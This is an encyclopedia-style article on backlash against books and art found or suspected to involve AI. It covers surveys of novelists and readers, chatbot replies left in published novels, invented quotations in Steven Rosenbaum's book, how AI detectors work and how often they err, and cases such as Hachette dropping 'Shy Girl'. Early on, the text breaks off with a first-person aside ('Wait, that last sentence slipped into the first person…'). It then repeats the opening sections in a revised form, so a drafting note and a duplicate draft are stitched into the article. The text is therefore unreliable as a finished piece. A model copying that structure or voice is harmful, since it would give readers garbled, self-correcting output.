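# Public backlash against creative works found or suspected to involve AI

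## What counts as AI use, and who objects to it

Readers, critics and institutions often turn against a book, story or picture when they learn or suspect that artificial intelligence (AI) helped make it. This is nearly always generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound on request. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette pulled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, over suspected AI text, though Ballard denies using AI to write it. Olga Tokarczuk, a Nobel laureate in literature, faced a backlash for saying on stage that she asks a chatbot what music her characters would listen to.

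In Ballard's case, people suspected that a chatbot had written sentences readers would pay for. Tokarczuk later insisted that she had used AI only for research. These are very different uses, yet Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026) presents both, almost back to back, as instances of authors using AI, and public argument usually treats them the same way.

### From looking things up to writing the whole book

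The lightest uses resemble consulting a reference book. Anthony Horowitz, who writes the Alex Rider novels, uses ChatGPT for what he calls "strictly research". For a scene set in 1933, he learned from it that the airport would be Croydon Aerodrome and that arriving passengers went first to a medical station. He took the description of a passport in the same scene from a printed book. Horowitz checks the chatbot's answers. When he once asked it for the plot of one of his own novels, it gave him the wrong one.

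Katie Prescott used NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents, to research her biography of the technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch. Her sources included some 2,000 pages of accounting judgement and the transcripts of a very long trial. The tool found scattered references to a Winnie-the-Pooh-themed presentation that, she says, an ordinary keyword search would have missed. The crime writer Ajay Chowdhury goes much further, Gulf Today reports. He has asked ChatGPT how a captive might escape a killer's trap with only fertiliser and gardening tools. He has also used it to restructure sections for pace, and he asks it for editorial feedback. He rejects about 95 per cent of its suggestions and writes the prose himself.

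In the most extreme cases, the model writes everything. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes Coral Hart, who used chatbots to write and publish 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year, and Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written entirely by ChatGPT.

Writers' organisations and publishers commonly distinguish between AI-assisted and AI-generated work, according to the literary sociologists Berglund and Steiner (2026) in *Bokbarometern 2026*, a Swedish survey of reading habits. A work is AI-assisted if a person made it while using AI for research, ideas, editing or parts of the execution, and AI-generated if a model produced the wording, image or sound itself. The book trade tends to be sceptical of AI-generated work and friendlier to AI-assisted work.

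Hachette tells its authors that it uses AI only for "operational" tasks and not "creative" ones, but admits that the difference can be difficult to define. Its examples of operational use include generating short marketing texts, according to Publishers Weekly. AI used for research can also affect the text itself. Readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* found quotations and citations that chatbots had invented or that appeared to be fabricated. Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude "during the research, writing and editing process".

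This is part of why people use the single word "AI" for the whole range in public argument. Another reason is that outsiders cannot see where on that range a work falls. Berglund and Steiner argue that readers can no longer tell from a text alone whether a model or a person wrote it. A reader who hears that a novelist "used AI" must therefore rely mostly on the novelist's account of what that meant. Berglund and Steiner also point out that authors have relied on computers since the 1980s, and that often nobody can now separate a writer's own ideas from a chatbot's suggestions.

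### How many creators use it

Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that 33% used AI in their writing process, the figure newspapers quote most often, while 67% said they never use it.

About 20% of the novelists surveyed used AI to find general facts or information, and around 8% used it to edit text they had written without it. Novelists objected more strongly when AI did more of the writing. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, and 87% about it writing even short sections. The share was 43% for editing, which many novelists regard as deeply creative work, and 30% for looking up facts. Novelists therefore disagree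 among themselves even about using AI for research.

Other surveys report higher numbers, mostly because they include other kinds of writers. *AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) found that 61% of writing professionals use AI tools, but that group includes public relations staff and people who write "thought leadership" for companies, who were the heaviest users. Journalists and fiction authors were the lightest. Among AI users, the most common tasks were suggesting titles (72%), search (71%), and brainstorming and finding words (68% each). Of the 291 fiction authors who took part, 42% used AI at least sometimes, according to Publishers Weekly's *New report examines writers attitudes toward AI* (2025). Very few fiction authors seem to use AI to generate text. Authors A.I.'s *The AI adoption gap for authors* puts the share at 11%, though the company sells AI tools to authors and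 has an interest in making common uses of AI seem normal.

All of these are self-reports, and admitting to AI use can damage a writer's reputation. Collett's respondents were anonymous, which should help, but some under-reporting still seems likely to me.

Wait, that last sentence slipped into the first person, so here is the section in full, corrected.

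## What counts as AI use, and who objects to it

Readers, critics and institutions often turn against a book, story or picture when they learn or suspect that artificial intelligence (AI) helped make it. This is nearly always generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound on request. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette pulled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, over suspected AI-generated text, though Ballard denies using AI to write it. Olga Tokarczuk, a Nobel laureate in literature, faced a backlash for saying on stage that she asks a chatbot what music her characters would listen to.

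Writing prose and doing research are very different uses of a chatbot. In Ballard's case, the suspicion was that a machine had written sentences readers would pay for, while Tokarczuk later insisted that she had used the technology only for research. Yet Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026) presents the two stories almost back to back as examples of authors using AI, and people who argue about the issue in public usually treat them the same way.

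### From looking things up to writing the whole book

The lightest uses resemble consulting a reference book. Anthony Horowitz, who wrote the Alex Rider novels, uses ChatGPT for what he calls "strictly research". For a scene set in 1933, he learned from it that the airport would be Croydon Aerodrome and that arriving passengers went first to a medical station. He took the scene's description of a passport from a printed book. Horowitz checks the chatbot's answers, which can be wrong. When he once asked it about one of his own novels, it gave him the wrong plot.

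Katie Prescott used NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads, to research her biography of the technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch. Her sources included some 2,000 pages of accounting judgement and the transcripts of a long trial. The tool found scattered references to a Winnie-the-Pooh-themed presentation that, she says, a keyword search would have missed. The crime writer Ajay Chowdhury uses AI much more extensively, Gulf Today reports. He has asked ChatGPT how a captive might escape a killer's trap with only fertiliser and gardening tools. He has also used it to restructure sections for pace, and he asks it for editorial feedback. He rejects about 95 per cent of its suggestions and writes the prose himself.

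In the most extensive form of AI use, the model writes everything. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Coral Hart, who used chatbots to write and publish 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year, and Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written entirely by ChatGPT.

The literary sociologists Berglund and Steiner (2026) report in *Bokbarometern 2026*, a Swedish survey of reading habits, that writers' organisations and publishers commonly divide AI use into two categories. A work is AI-assisted if a person made it while using AI for research, ideas, editing or parts of the execution. It is AI-generated if a model produced the wording, image or sound itself. The trade tends to be sceptical of AI-generated work and friendlier to AI-assisted work.

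The line between kinds of AI use is hard to draw, though. Hachette tells authors that its uses of AI are "operational" rather than "creative", but admits that the difference can be difficult to define. According to Publishers Weekly, the company's examples include generating short marketing texts. Errors from AI-assisted research can also end up in the published text. Readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* found quotations and citations that chatbots had invented or that appeared to be fabricated. According to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026), Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude "during the research, writing and editing process".

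This is partly why people arguing in public use one word, "AI", for the whole range. They also do so because outsiders cannot see where on the range a work sits. Berglund and Steiner say that reading a text is no longer enough to tell whether a model or a person wrote it. A reader who hears that a novelist "used AI" therefore has little but the novelist's word for what that meant.

### How many creators use it

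For *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025. A third (33%) said they used AI in their writing process, while 67% said they never use it.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that about 20% of the novelists used AI to find general facts or information, and around 8% used it to edit text they had written without it. Almost all (97%) were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, and 87% were about it writing even short sections. The share fell to 43% for editing, which many novelists regard as deeply creative work, and to 30% for looking up facts, which was still higher than the share who used AI for that purpose.

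Other surveys produce higher numbers, at least partly because they include other kinds of writers. *AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) found that 61% of writing professionals use AI tools. Public relations staff and people who write "thought leadership" pieces were the most likely to use them, and journalists and fiction authors the least. Among AI users, the most common tasks were suggesting titles (72%), search (71%), brainstorming (68%) and finding words (68%). Of the 291 fiction authors in the survey, 42% used AI at least sometimes, according to Publishers Weekly's *New report examines writers attitudes toward AI* (2025). Few fiction authors seem to use AI to generate text. Authors A.I.'s *The AI adoption gap for authors* puts the share at 11%, though the company is not a neutral source because it offers AI tools to authors.

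All of these are self-reports, and admitting to AI use can hurt a writer's reputation. Collett's respondents were anonymous, which should have made them more candid, but some of the 67% may still have chosen not to disclose AI use.

A team that included Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan avoided the problem by testing books instead of asking authors. They ran 14,419 self-published genre novels, on sale at Amazon between 2023 and mid-2026, through Pangram, an AI detector (software that estimates from a text's statistical features whether an AI model wrote it). Krass reports that the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20% of the books. That result depends on the detector's accuracy. It also concerns a part of the market where no editor has to approve a book before it goes on sale, whereas 90% of Collett's novelists publish through traditional houses.

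### Who reacts, and what they can do

Individually, readers have the least power, but they often act first. They can leave bad reviews, post their suspicions or choose not to buy. One reviewer of a book sold under Johns's name wrote "Shame on Amazon", complaining that the company had not told customers what they were buying. Readers had been raising concerns about *Shy Girl* for months before Hachette acted.

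Fellow creators can sign letters, criticise a colleague by name and organise, but they cannot cancel anyone's contract. In March 2026 around 10,000 authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Jeanette Winterson, published an "empty" book to protest against AI firms' use of their work. This anger at the AI industry is easy to confuse with anger at other writers.

The heaviest sanctions, such as dropping a book or withdrawing a prize, come from the publishers, agents, prize juries, galleries and platforms that decide which works reach an audience. Gulf Today reports that The New York Times cut ties with a freelance journalist who had used AI to help write a book review. Literary agents and magazines have begun posting notices discouraging AI writing, according to The Spectator Australia's *Book publishers must fight back against AI* (2026). Kevin Duffy, founder of the small British publisher Bluemoose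 Books, plans to put an "AI free" stamp on its covers and let the public decide.

Gatekeepers also watch the other two groups. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that publishers who restrict authors' use of AI tend to be taking "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle", and that Hachette grew concerned only after reviewers and readers had pushed back. If she is right, publishers base their decisions partly on what they expect readers to tolerate. Penguin Random House tries to address AI use earlier. Its contracts require "original" work, but that word is open to interpretation, so the company has trained editorial staff to agree limits on AI use directly with authors and illustrators.

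### The objections

Deception is the complaint that the audience did not know AI was used. It depends on whether the use came out through disclosure, which is the creator's or publisher's own statement that AI was used, or through exposure, which is when somebody else reveals or alleges it. Some of the literary professionals in Collett's survey feared that undisclosed use would weaken trust between writers and readers, and some novelists worried that suspicion alone could damage them. In a Pew Research Center survey that Search Engine Journal's *Pew* summarises, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% felt confident that they could.

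Another complaint is that authors who use AI skip the hard part of writing. The novelist Stephen May worries that AI removes the necessary "friction" and "pain" from a first draft and makes the finished book worse. Collett found a related fear that young people who hand the work over early might never develop the imagination and resilience that writing demands.

People also object to how the models were trained. AI companies used huge numbers of books, many of them from pirate libraries, without asking or paying the authors. In Collett's survey, 59% of novelists said they knew their work had been used to train AI. *New Report Weighs Pros and Cons of AI* (Milliot, 2026) reports that 86% of 559 book professionals in the US and Canada named inadequate controls on copyrighted material as a concern, making it the most common one. Five large publishers have sued Meta over the alleged pirating of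 works to train its models; Meta denies wrongdoing. Unlike the complaint about effort, the complaint about training data applies to every use of the technology. Someone who thinks the tool itself rests on theft has no particular reason to distinguish Horowitz's question about an airport from Hart's 200 novels, which also helps explain why people keep using the single word "AI" for both. Horowitz assumes that his own books are in the training data but uses ChatGPT anyway, arguing that nearly everything people eat or wear is compromised in some way.

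Lost income is a more immediate worry. The University of Cambridge reports that 39% of novelists said generative AI had already cut their earnings, and 85% expected it to. Few live on novels alone. The median UK author earned £7,000 in 2022, and many depend on copywriting or translation, the sort of work that AI is now taking. Some authors have found books on Amazon under their names that they never wrote. The volume of books is another concern. In the Amazon sample that Krass describes, the catalogue grew 38-fold between January 2023 and March 2026, while quarterly sales grew sevenfold.

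Many people also think AI work is bad. The Spectator Australia calls AI writing "God-awful", saying it seems intelligent at first but proves empty. Some Swedish respondents made similar criticisms, though Berglund and Steiner could not tell whether these respondents had read any AI-written books or were repeating a general impression.

The most common reason in the Swedish data was the wish for a human being behind the text. Just over half of the respondents explained their answer in their own words, and more than half of those explanations came down to this wish. "I am interested in people's thoughts, not simulated thoughts," one wrote. Loyalty to authors and their livelihoods came second. The wish for a human voice is close to the complaint about effort, but it is harder to satisfy. Better prose would answer an objection about quality, and payment might answer one about training, but Berglund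 and Steiner conclude that AI-written books hold no interest for people who want a human author, however good the books become.

### What the public says when asked

For the Swedish figures, Kantar Media surveyed 1,031 people aged 18 to 84 from a randomly recruited panel in January 2026 and weighted the results to match the population. The Swedish Publishers' Association paid for the survey, and Berglund and Steiner analysed it as independent researchers. Kantar asked people how they felt about reading or listening to literature "wholly or partly written with the help of AI". Forty per cent were very negative, 25% were fairly negative and only 3% were positive. The rest had no strong view or did not know. The negative share had been 58% a year earlier, and most of the rise came from people who had previously been unsure.

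In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they "really like." Pew reported in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025) that 49% said they would like the painting less and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%.

The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show a difference between Swedes and Americans. Pew's respondents imagined a work they had already enjoyed, while the Swedes judged books they had not encountered. Pew's paintings were plainly AI-generated, but the Swedish phrase "wholly or partly" covers everything from a novel written by a chatbot to a paragraph of suggestions, so respondents who object only to the first could not say so. Both surveys also asked people to predict their own behaviour, which people are not especially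 good at.

In both polls, young adults were more negative than older people. Among Americans under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. In Sweden, 72% of people under 30 were negative about AI in books, the highest share of any age group, but that group also had the highest share who were very positive (1.3%). Berglund and Steiner suggest that young adults know the technology better and so have firmer opinions both for and against it.

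Public opinion varies with how AI is used. Among Swedish audiobook listeners who had tried synthetic narration, 54% were positive about it, but only 15% were positive about AI translation and 8% about AI-written literature. YouGov's *What do the public think of AI written articles* reports a similar pattern for journalism rather than fiction. Of the 2,014 British adults surveyed in February 2026, 71% wanted publications to disclose AI-written summaries and 60% wanted them to disclose AI-generated ideas for articles. Even for proofreading, 49% wanted disclosure.

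## How AI use is noticed: leftover prompts, style, reviews and detectors

Evidence of undisclosed AI use varies in strength. A chatbot's reply left in a published novel comes close to proof, while a reader's sense that the prose sounds mechanical proves very little. A detector's result usually falls in between, and how much it proves depends on the detector and on how many works people have run through it.

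### Chatbot text left in the book

In May 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a fantasy romance by Lena McDonald, found a stray sentence in the middle of a love scene. It began "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style", referring to another novelist. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reports that the sentence was no longer in the copy its reporter bought, but readers' screenshots of it were still up on Goodreads and in the book's Amazon reviews.

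Slashdot (2025), summarising the same article, quotes a similar line from K.C. Crowne's *Dark Obsession*: "Here's an enhanced version of your passage, making Elena more relatable". Readers also found such text in a book by Rania Faris. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Prompts Left in Print?*, the excerpts spread quickly across Reddit, Goodreads and Bluesky.

The leftover lines quoted here read as the chatbot's replies, apparently pasted into the manuscript along with the passage the author wanted. Press reports call them prompts, but a prompt is what the user types. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for such lines. If the screenshots are genuine, a chatbot rewrote at least that passage of McDonald's novel, and someone had asked it to imitate a named writer.

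One stray chatbot reply doesn't show how much of the rest of the book came from a chatbot. The author may have generated the whole novel with AI or asked for help only once. The words "rewritten" and "your passage" both suggest an earlier draft, which a person may well have written.

### Invented quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* came out in May 2026 with a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Some of its false quotations were attributed to living people, whom reporters could ask. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections the paper reviewed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said of hers that she "never said that". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two lines supposedly from her book "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong".

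Other quotations were partly right. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, said the words Rosenbaum quotes, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book he cites. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second.

False quotations alone are weaker evidence of AI use than a stray chatbot reply. Writers invented quotations long before chatbots existed, and Broussard's could be an ordinary mistake in someone's notes. Rosenbaum's own statement ties the errors to AI. He admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", said he had not meant to fabricate anyone's views, and pointed out that the book's acknowledgements had disclosed his AI use.

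Whether AI also wrote the prose remains disputed. After WIRED published an excerpt, a reader complained that it looked "blatantly AI-written". AI Directory reports that the magazine ran the excerpt through several detectors, which suggested it was likely AI-generated. One of them, Pangram, classed 53% of the full book as AI-generated and another 9% as likely AI-assisted. Rosenbaum said he had used AI for research, brainstorming, structure and "language refinement", but denied that the excerpt was unedited AI text. WIRED could not establish how he had worked and retracted the excerpt.

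### Sentences that sound like a chatbot

Many accusations start from style alone. According to Pangram, one began with a post complaining of "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences in a story that went on to win the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The writer was cleared of misconduct. Readers also point to em dashes, lists of three and certain words, such as "testament" and "crucial".

Chatbots do have recognizable writing habits. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to identify which company's model had written a text and explain their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon described each company's style in broadly similar terms. OpenAI's stories had clipped dialogue and aphorisms, and its writing often relied on balanced contrasts, a pattern that includes "not X, but Y". Google's writing piled up adjectives and reused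 the same few names for invented people. Opus 5.5 described Anthropic's stories as ending quietly and referring back to their openings.

But chatbots learned to write from people. Antithesis and the list of three are standard devices of classical rhetoric, and plenty of novelists use both often. A habit is evidence of AI use only to the extent that it appears more often in AI text than in comparable human text. Suppose, hypothetically, that a habit appears in 60% of AI-written stories and 30% of human ones. Finding it in a story doubles the odds that AI wrote it. If only 2% of the stories in a competition are AI-written, the chance for that story rises from 2% to about 4%.

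Several stylistic habits together are stronger evidence of AI use than one alone, but not as strong as multiplying the evidence from each would suggest, because a human writer who likes aphorisms probably likes antithesis too. The signs also go out of date, since each new model has slightly different ones.

### How well people can tell

People who have experience with chatbots are much better at recognizing AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by humans or AI. Half the articles came from publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, and AI models wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles.

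Four of the nine participants never used chatbots, or never used them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to chance. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, although a good deal of competent journalism is also neutral in tone.

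The other five used chatbots regularly for writing and editing. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the AI texts and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. These five judged 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had disguised to escape detection, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

The readers were less reliable individually. One wrongly labeled 30% of the human-written articles in one batch as AI-generated. Another did well until the researchers switched to a newer OpenAI model, then caught only 17% of its articles and none of the disguised ones. Someone who denounces a novel as AI-written on social media is at best as reliable as one of these readers, without four others to outvote a mistake.

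People who screen writing for a living seem to fall between the two groups. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had five admissions officers at an American master's programme rate how likely each of up to 100 essays was to be AI-written. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70, which means that, given one AI essay and one human essay, the ratings would put them in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had no confessions to check the ratings against, so they treated a detector's results as the truth.

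The officers also gave essays lower marks for quality when they suspected AI use, even after the researchers adjusted for a separate measure of quality. Suspicion can therefore hurt a writer even if nobody accuses them.

### How a detector reaches a score

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every word a probability based on the words before it, and the detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

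score = (1/n) × Σ log p(word | all the words before it)

Here n is the number of words and Σ means adding up over all the words. A high average means most of the words were predictable to the model, and the detector treats this as a sign that a model wrote the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this as the simplest detection method. Its weakness is that plain or formulaic human prose is also predictable. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time often labelled the work of non-native English writers as AI-written, as Fortune (2023) reported.

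Pangram, by contrast, is a neural network trained on examples. For a given human text, the company has an AI model write a closely matching text, called a "mirror". Because the two texts are alike in most other ways, the network has to learn differences in how people and models write. The company also looks for human texts that the network misclassifies as AI-written and adds them, with mirrors, to the training material.

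The detector splits a new text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-generated, and combines the results into an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Current versions also report an "AI fraction", an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated. The 53% for Rosenbaum's book is this kind of estimate, which people easily misread as a 53% chance that he used AI.

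A network of this kind produces a verdict without reasons. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called it a black box. An accused author can dispute the verdict but has no reasoning to rebut. The score also can't show whether the credited author or someone who edited the manuscript used the chatbot.

### How often detectors are wrong

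Detector companies advertise nearly perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text. But the relevant figure for an accused writer is the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags.

In independent tests, the best detectors have rarely mistaken human writing for AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including novels. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and it was the only detector to keep false positives below a strict cap of 0.5%. An open-source detector did far worse. Epoch AI, a research group, later tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while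 Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%.

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, by the standard rule of thumb that zero errors in n trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. In a much larger test by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. By the same rule, that puts the upper limit at about 0.03% for texts like those.

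Tests on old published texts may overstate a detector's accuracy, however. The blogger veryfineprint, in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, notes that Pangram might have memorised well-known human works during training and recognise them. Isley and colleagues address this concern best, because they tested private admissions essays. Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of the essays from 2020 to 2022, before applicants had ChatGPT, as AI. With GPTZero, the researchers found no sign of extra false positives for international applicants, so the bias that Liang and colleagues reported may have faded in the better tools.

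Pangram also labels some text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. If "mixed" counts as an accusation, the false-positive rate on the same essays rises to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Applicants submitted several essays each, and between 6% and 12% of these innocent applicants had at least one essay labelled "mixed" or "AI". A novelist faces the same risk when critics test a book chapter by chapter. If each chapter had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a 30-chapter book would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Short extracts are riskier still, because the commercial detectors lose accuracy on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

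Free or obscure tools can be very unreliable. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on ten of its own articles from before the chatbot era. Pangram rated all ten as 0% AI. ZeroGPT rated a notice congratulating Louise Erdrich on her Pulitzer Prize as 76.3% AI, and Sidekicker.ai rated it as 100%. WIRED also used ZeroGPT, among other tools, on Rosenbaum's excerpt. Originality.ai did well on the Guild's articles, but ten texts are too few to reveal an error rate of around 4%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports, as Epoch AI does, that Originality.ai tends to label human text as AI.

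Detectors also miss some AI text. In Epoch AI's test, they caught nearly all the AI text that came from a simple prompt. When the researchers gave the models five passages by a real author to imitate, the detectors missed about 13% of the results on average, though only 1% to 5% of the fiction. A "human" result therefore does not rule out AI use. Good detectors also sometimes disagree. On 1,000 newspaper articles, half labelled human by Pangram and half labelled AI, GPTZero gave the opposite label to 118, nearly all of which Pangram had labelled AI.

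People often ask a chatbot whether AI wrote something. Until recently, the answers were close to useless. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 55% at telling who had written the prose. The newest models match the AI detector Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones.

Some AI models can also tell when a person has put an AI's ideas into their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas behind human prose 98% of the time in a small sample, while Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. If results like Fable's hold up, an author who takes a plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence personally may no longer go undetected.

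### Why a small error rate can accuse many innocent people

If 2% of the 10,000 entries in a competition are AI-written, a detector that catches 95% of AI text will correctly flag 190 of those 200. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 human entries, that adds another 98. About a third of the 288 entrants under suspicion will have done nothing wrong, even though the detector is 99% accurate on human writing.

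The result changes a great deal with the false-positive rate, and with how common AI writing is among the entries:

| AI-written entries | False-positive rate | AI entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% | 190 | 372 | 66% |
| 2% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |

The top row uses the false-positive rate that Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai. At that rate, two in three accusations would be false. At a rate of 0.1%, about one in twenty would be false, but about ten innocent writers would still have to defend themselves. The largest tests suggest that Pangram's "AI" label does at least that well.

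A detector's flag is stronger evidence when someone already had a good reason to suspect the work, such as a stray chatbot reply, because AI text is more common among works tested for such reasons. Suspicion based on style adds less than it seems to, because the reader and the detector are both reacting to the same prose. A human author who writes like a chatbot may well be suspected by the reader and flagged by the detector.

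### What Amazon reviewers mean by "AI-generated"

Most readers never use a detector, and their suspicions appear in reviews. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 1,577 Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in February and March 2026 and focused on the 863 that gave three stars or fewer. The books came from eight categories, of which three were about AI, two covered other technical subjects (computer security and programming languages), and three were non-technical (American history, motivational self-help and gardening).

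The AI model GPT-5.2 scored every critical review from 1 to 10 on how prominent each of five complaints was, including the complaint that AI had written the book. Dibia counted a score of 5 or more on the AI complaint as suspicion. A second model rescored a fifth of the full set of reviews and agreed almost perfectly with the first on that complaint. In a human check of 50 reviews, 49 received the same classification.

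Only 38 of the 863 reviews (4.4%) expressed suspicion of AI use. The share was highest for books on generative AI, at 35.1%, followed by gardening at 5.7% and the other two AI categories at about 3%. American history had the lowest share, at 0.8%. The 35.1% needs some caution because it represents 13 of 37 reviews, all of them about three books. Nine are about one self-published book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, which still has an average rating of 4.1 stars.

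Reviewers who suspected AI were mostly unhappy with the content. They complained much more than other critical reviewers about shallowness (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (0.78), and less about matters such as misleading titles. The book's subject seems to affect whether disappointed readers blame AI. In reviews with strong complaints of shallowness, 13.0% of reviewers also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was on a non-technical subject. Books about AI may make readers more likely to suspect it, or more of those books may actually be AI-generated. Dibia's data cannot separate the two explanations.

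In many reviews, "AI-generated" is used as an insult. Dibia uses the term "ambient suspicion" for cases where a lone reviewer finds a book generic and calls it AI-generated. One reader said in 2024 that most of a book published in 2018 was AI-generated, and another said in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both books predate ChatGPT, so both accusations are false if taken literally. Of the 36 reviews whose reasons Dibia could classify, seven gave no evidence, and most of the others cited style, shallowness or bad writing.

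Reviewers' reasons for suspecting AI can contradict what skilled readers look for. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, while the experienced chatbot users in the study by Russell and colleagues took flawless grammar as one, so a writer could be accused for either.

Other reviewers make a factual claim and back it up. One wrote that the author of a herbal guide "doesn't exist" and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Buyers of a colouring book pointed to pictures with errors typical of AI images. Dibia calls suspicion corroborated when several reviewers of the same book independently cite concrete evidence like this. Eight of the 78 books drew suspicion from two or more reviewers, but reviewers pointed to such physical signs in only four of them. Agreement alone is weak support because reviewers can all repeat the same unsupported hunch.

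The study does not measure how many bestsellers contain AI text. Nobody knows who or what wrote the books in the sample, and Dibia makes no claim about any of them. The study is also weighted towards harsh reviews that other shoppers had voted helpful, so it reflects the criticism a buyer is most likely to see rather than what readers in general think. Two of the 38 reviews that the automated scoring marked as suspicious did not mention AI authorship. One was from 2018, when the reviewer could only have been complaining about a human ghostwriter.

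## Novels that publishers dropped over suspected AI use

Three novels lost a publisher in 2026 because of suspected AI use. Hachette dropped Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* in March. Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his unpublished debut in July, ending a deal with Minotaur Books. In October the Quebec publisher Les Éditions du Boréal broke with Thélyson Orélien, who wrote *C'était ça ou mourir*. All three authors deny that a machine wrote their books, and none of the publishers or agents made public any proof that one did.

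### *Shy Girl*

Ballard first published *Shy Girl* herself. It sold well enough that Hachette's British arm bought it and published an edition in November 2025. Orbit, a Hachette imprint, planned an American edition for April 2026. Some readers had suspected AI use before Hachette bought the book. *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, in the literary newsletter countercraft, reports that Ballard had admitted using a painting without credit on the self-published cover.

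Complaints continued after the British release, with readers objecting to the prose, the errors and what they saw as a lack of depth. One YouTube review, nearly three hours long, called the book "ai slop" in its title and reached 1.2 million views. The British edition sold 1,800 copies. The complaints were mostly about style and quality, which are weak evidence of AI use.

Hachette sold the book for about four months. It took the novel off its website shortly after The New York Times approached the company with evidence of AI use, Publishers Weekly reports. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. In a statement, the company cited its commitment to "original creative expression" and said that it requires submissions to be the author's own work and asks authors whether they are using AI.

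Hachette told the Times that it had carried out a "thorough and lengthy review of the text". Countercraft says it is unclear how that review identified AI use, and quotes the publishing journalist Jane Friedman as saying that Hachette seemed to have cancelled the book only after the newspaper's queries. A review may already have been under way when the Times called. But readers' suspicions were months old by then, and the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known about them. He pointed out that publishers buy self-published books mainly because people are talking about them online.

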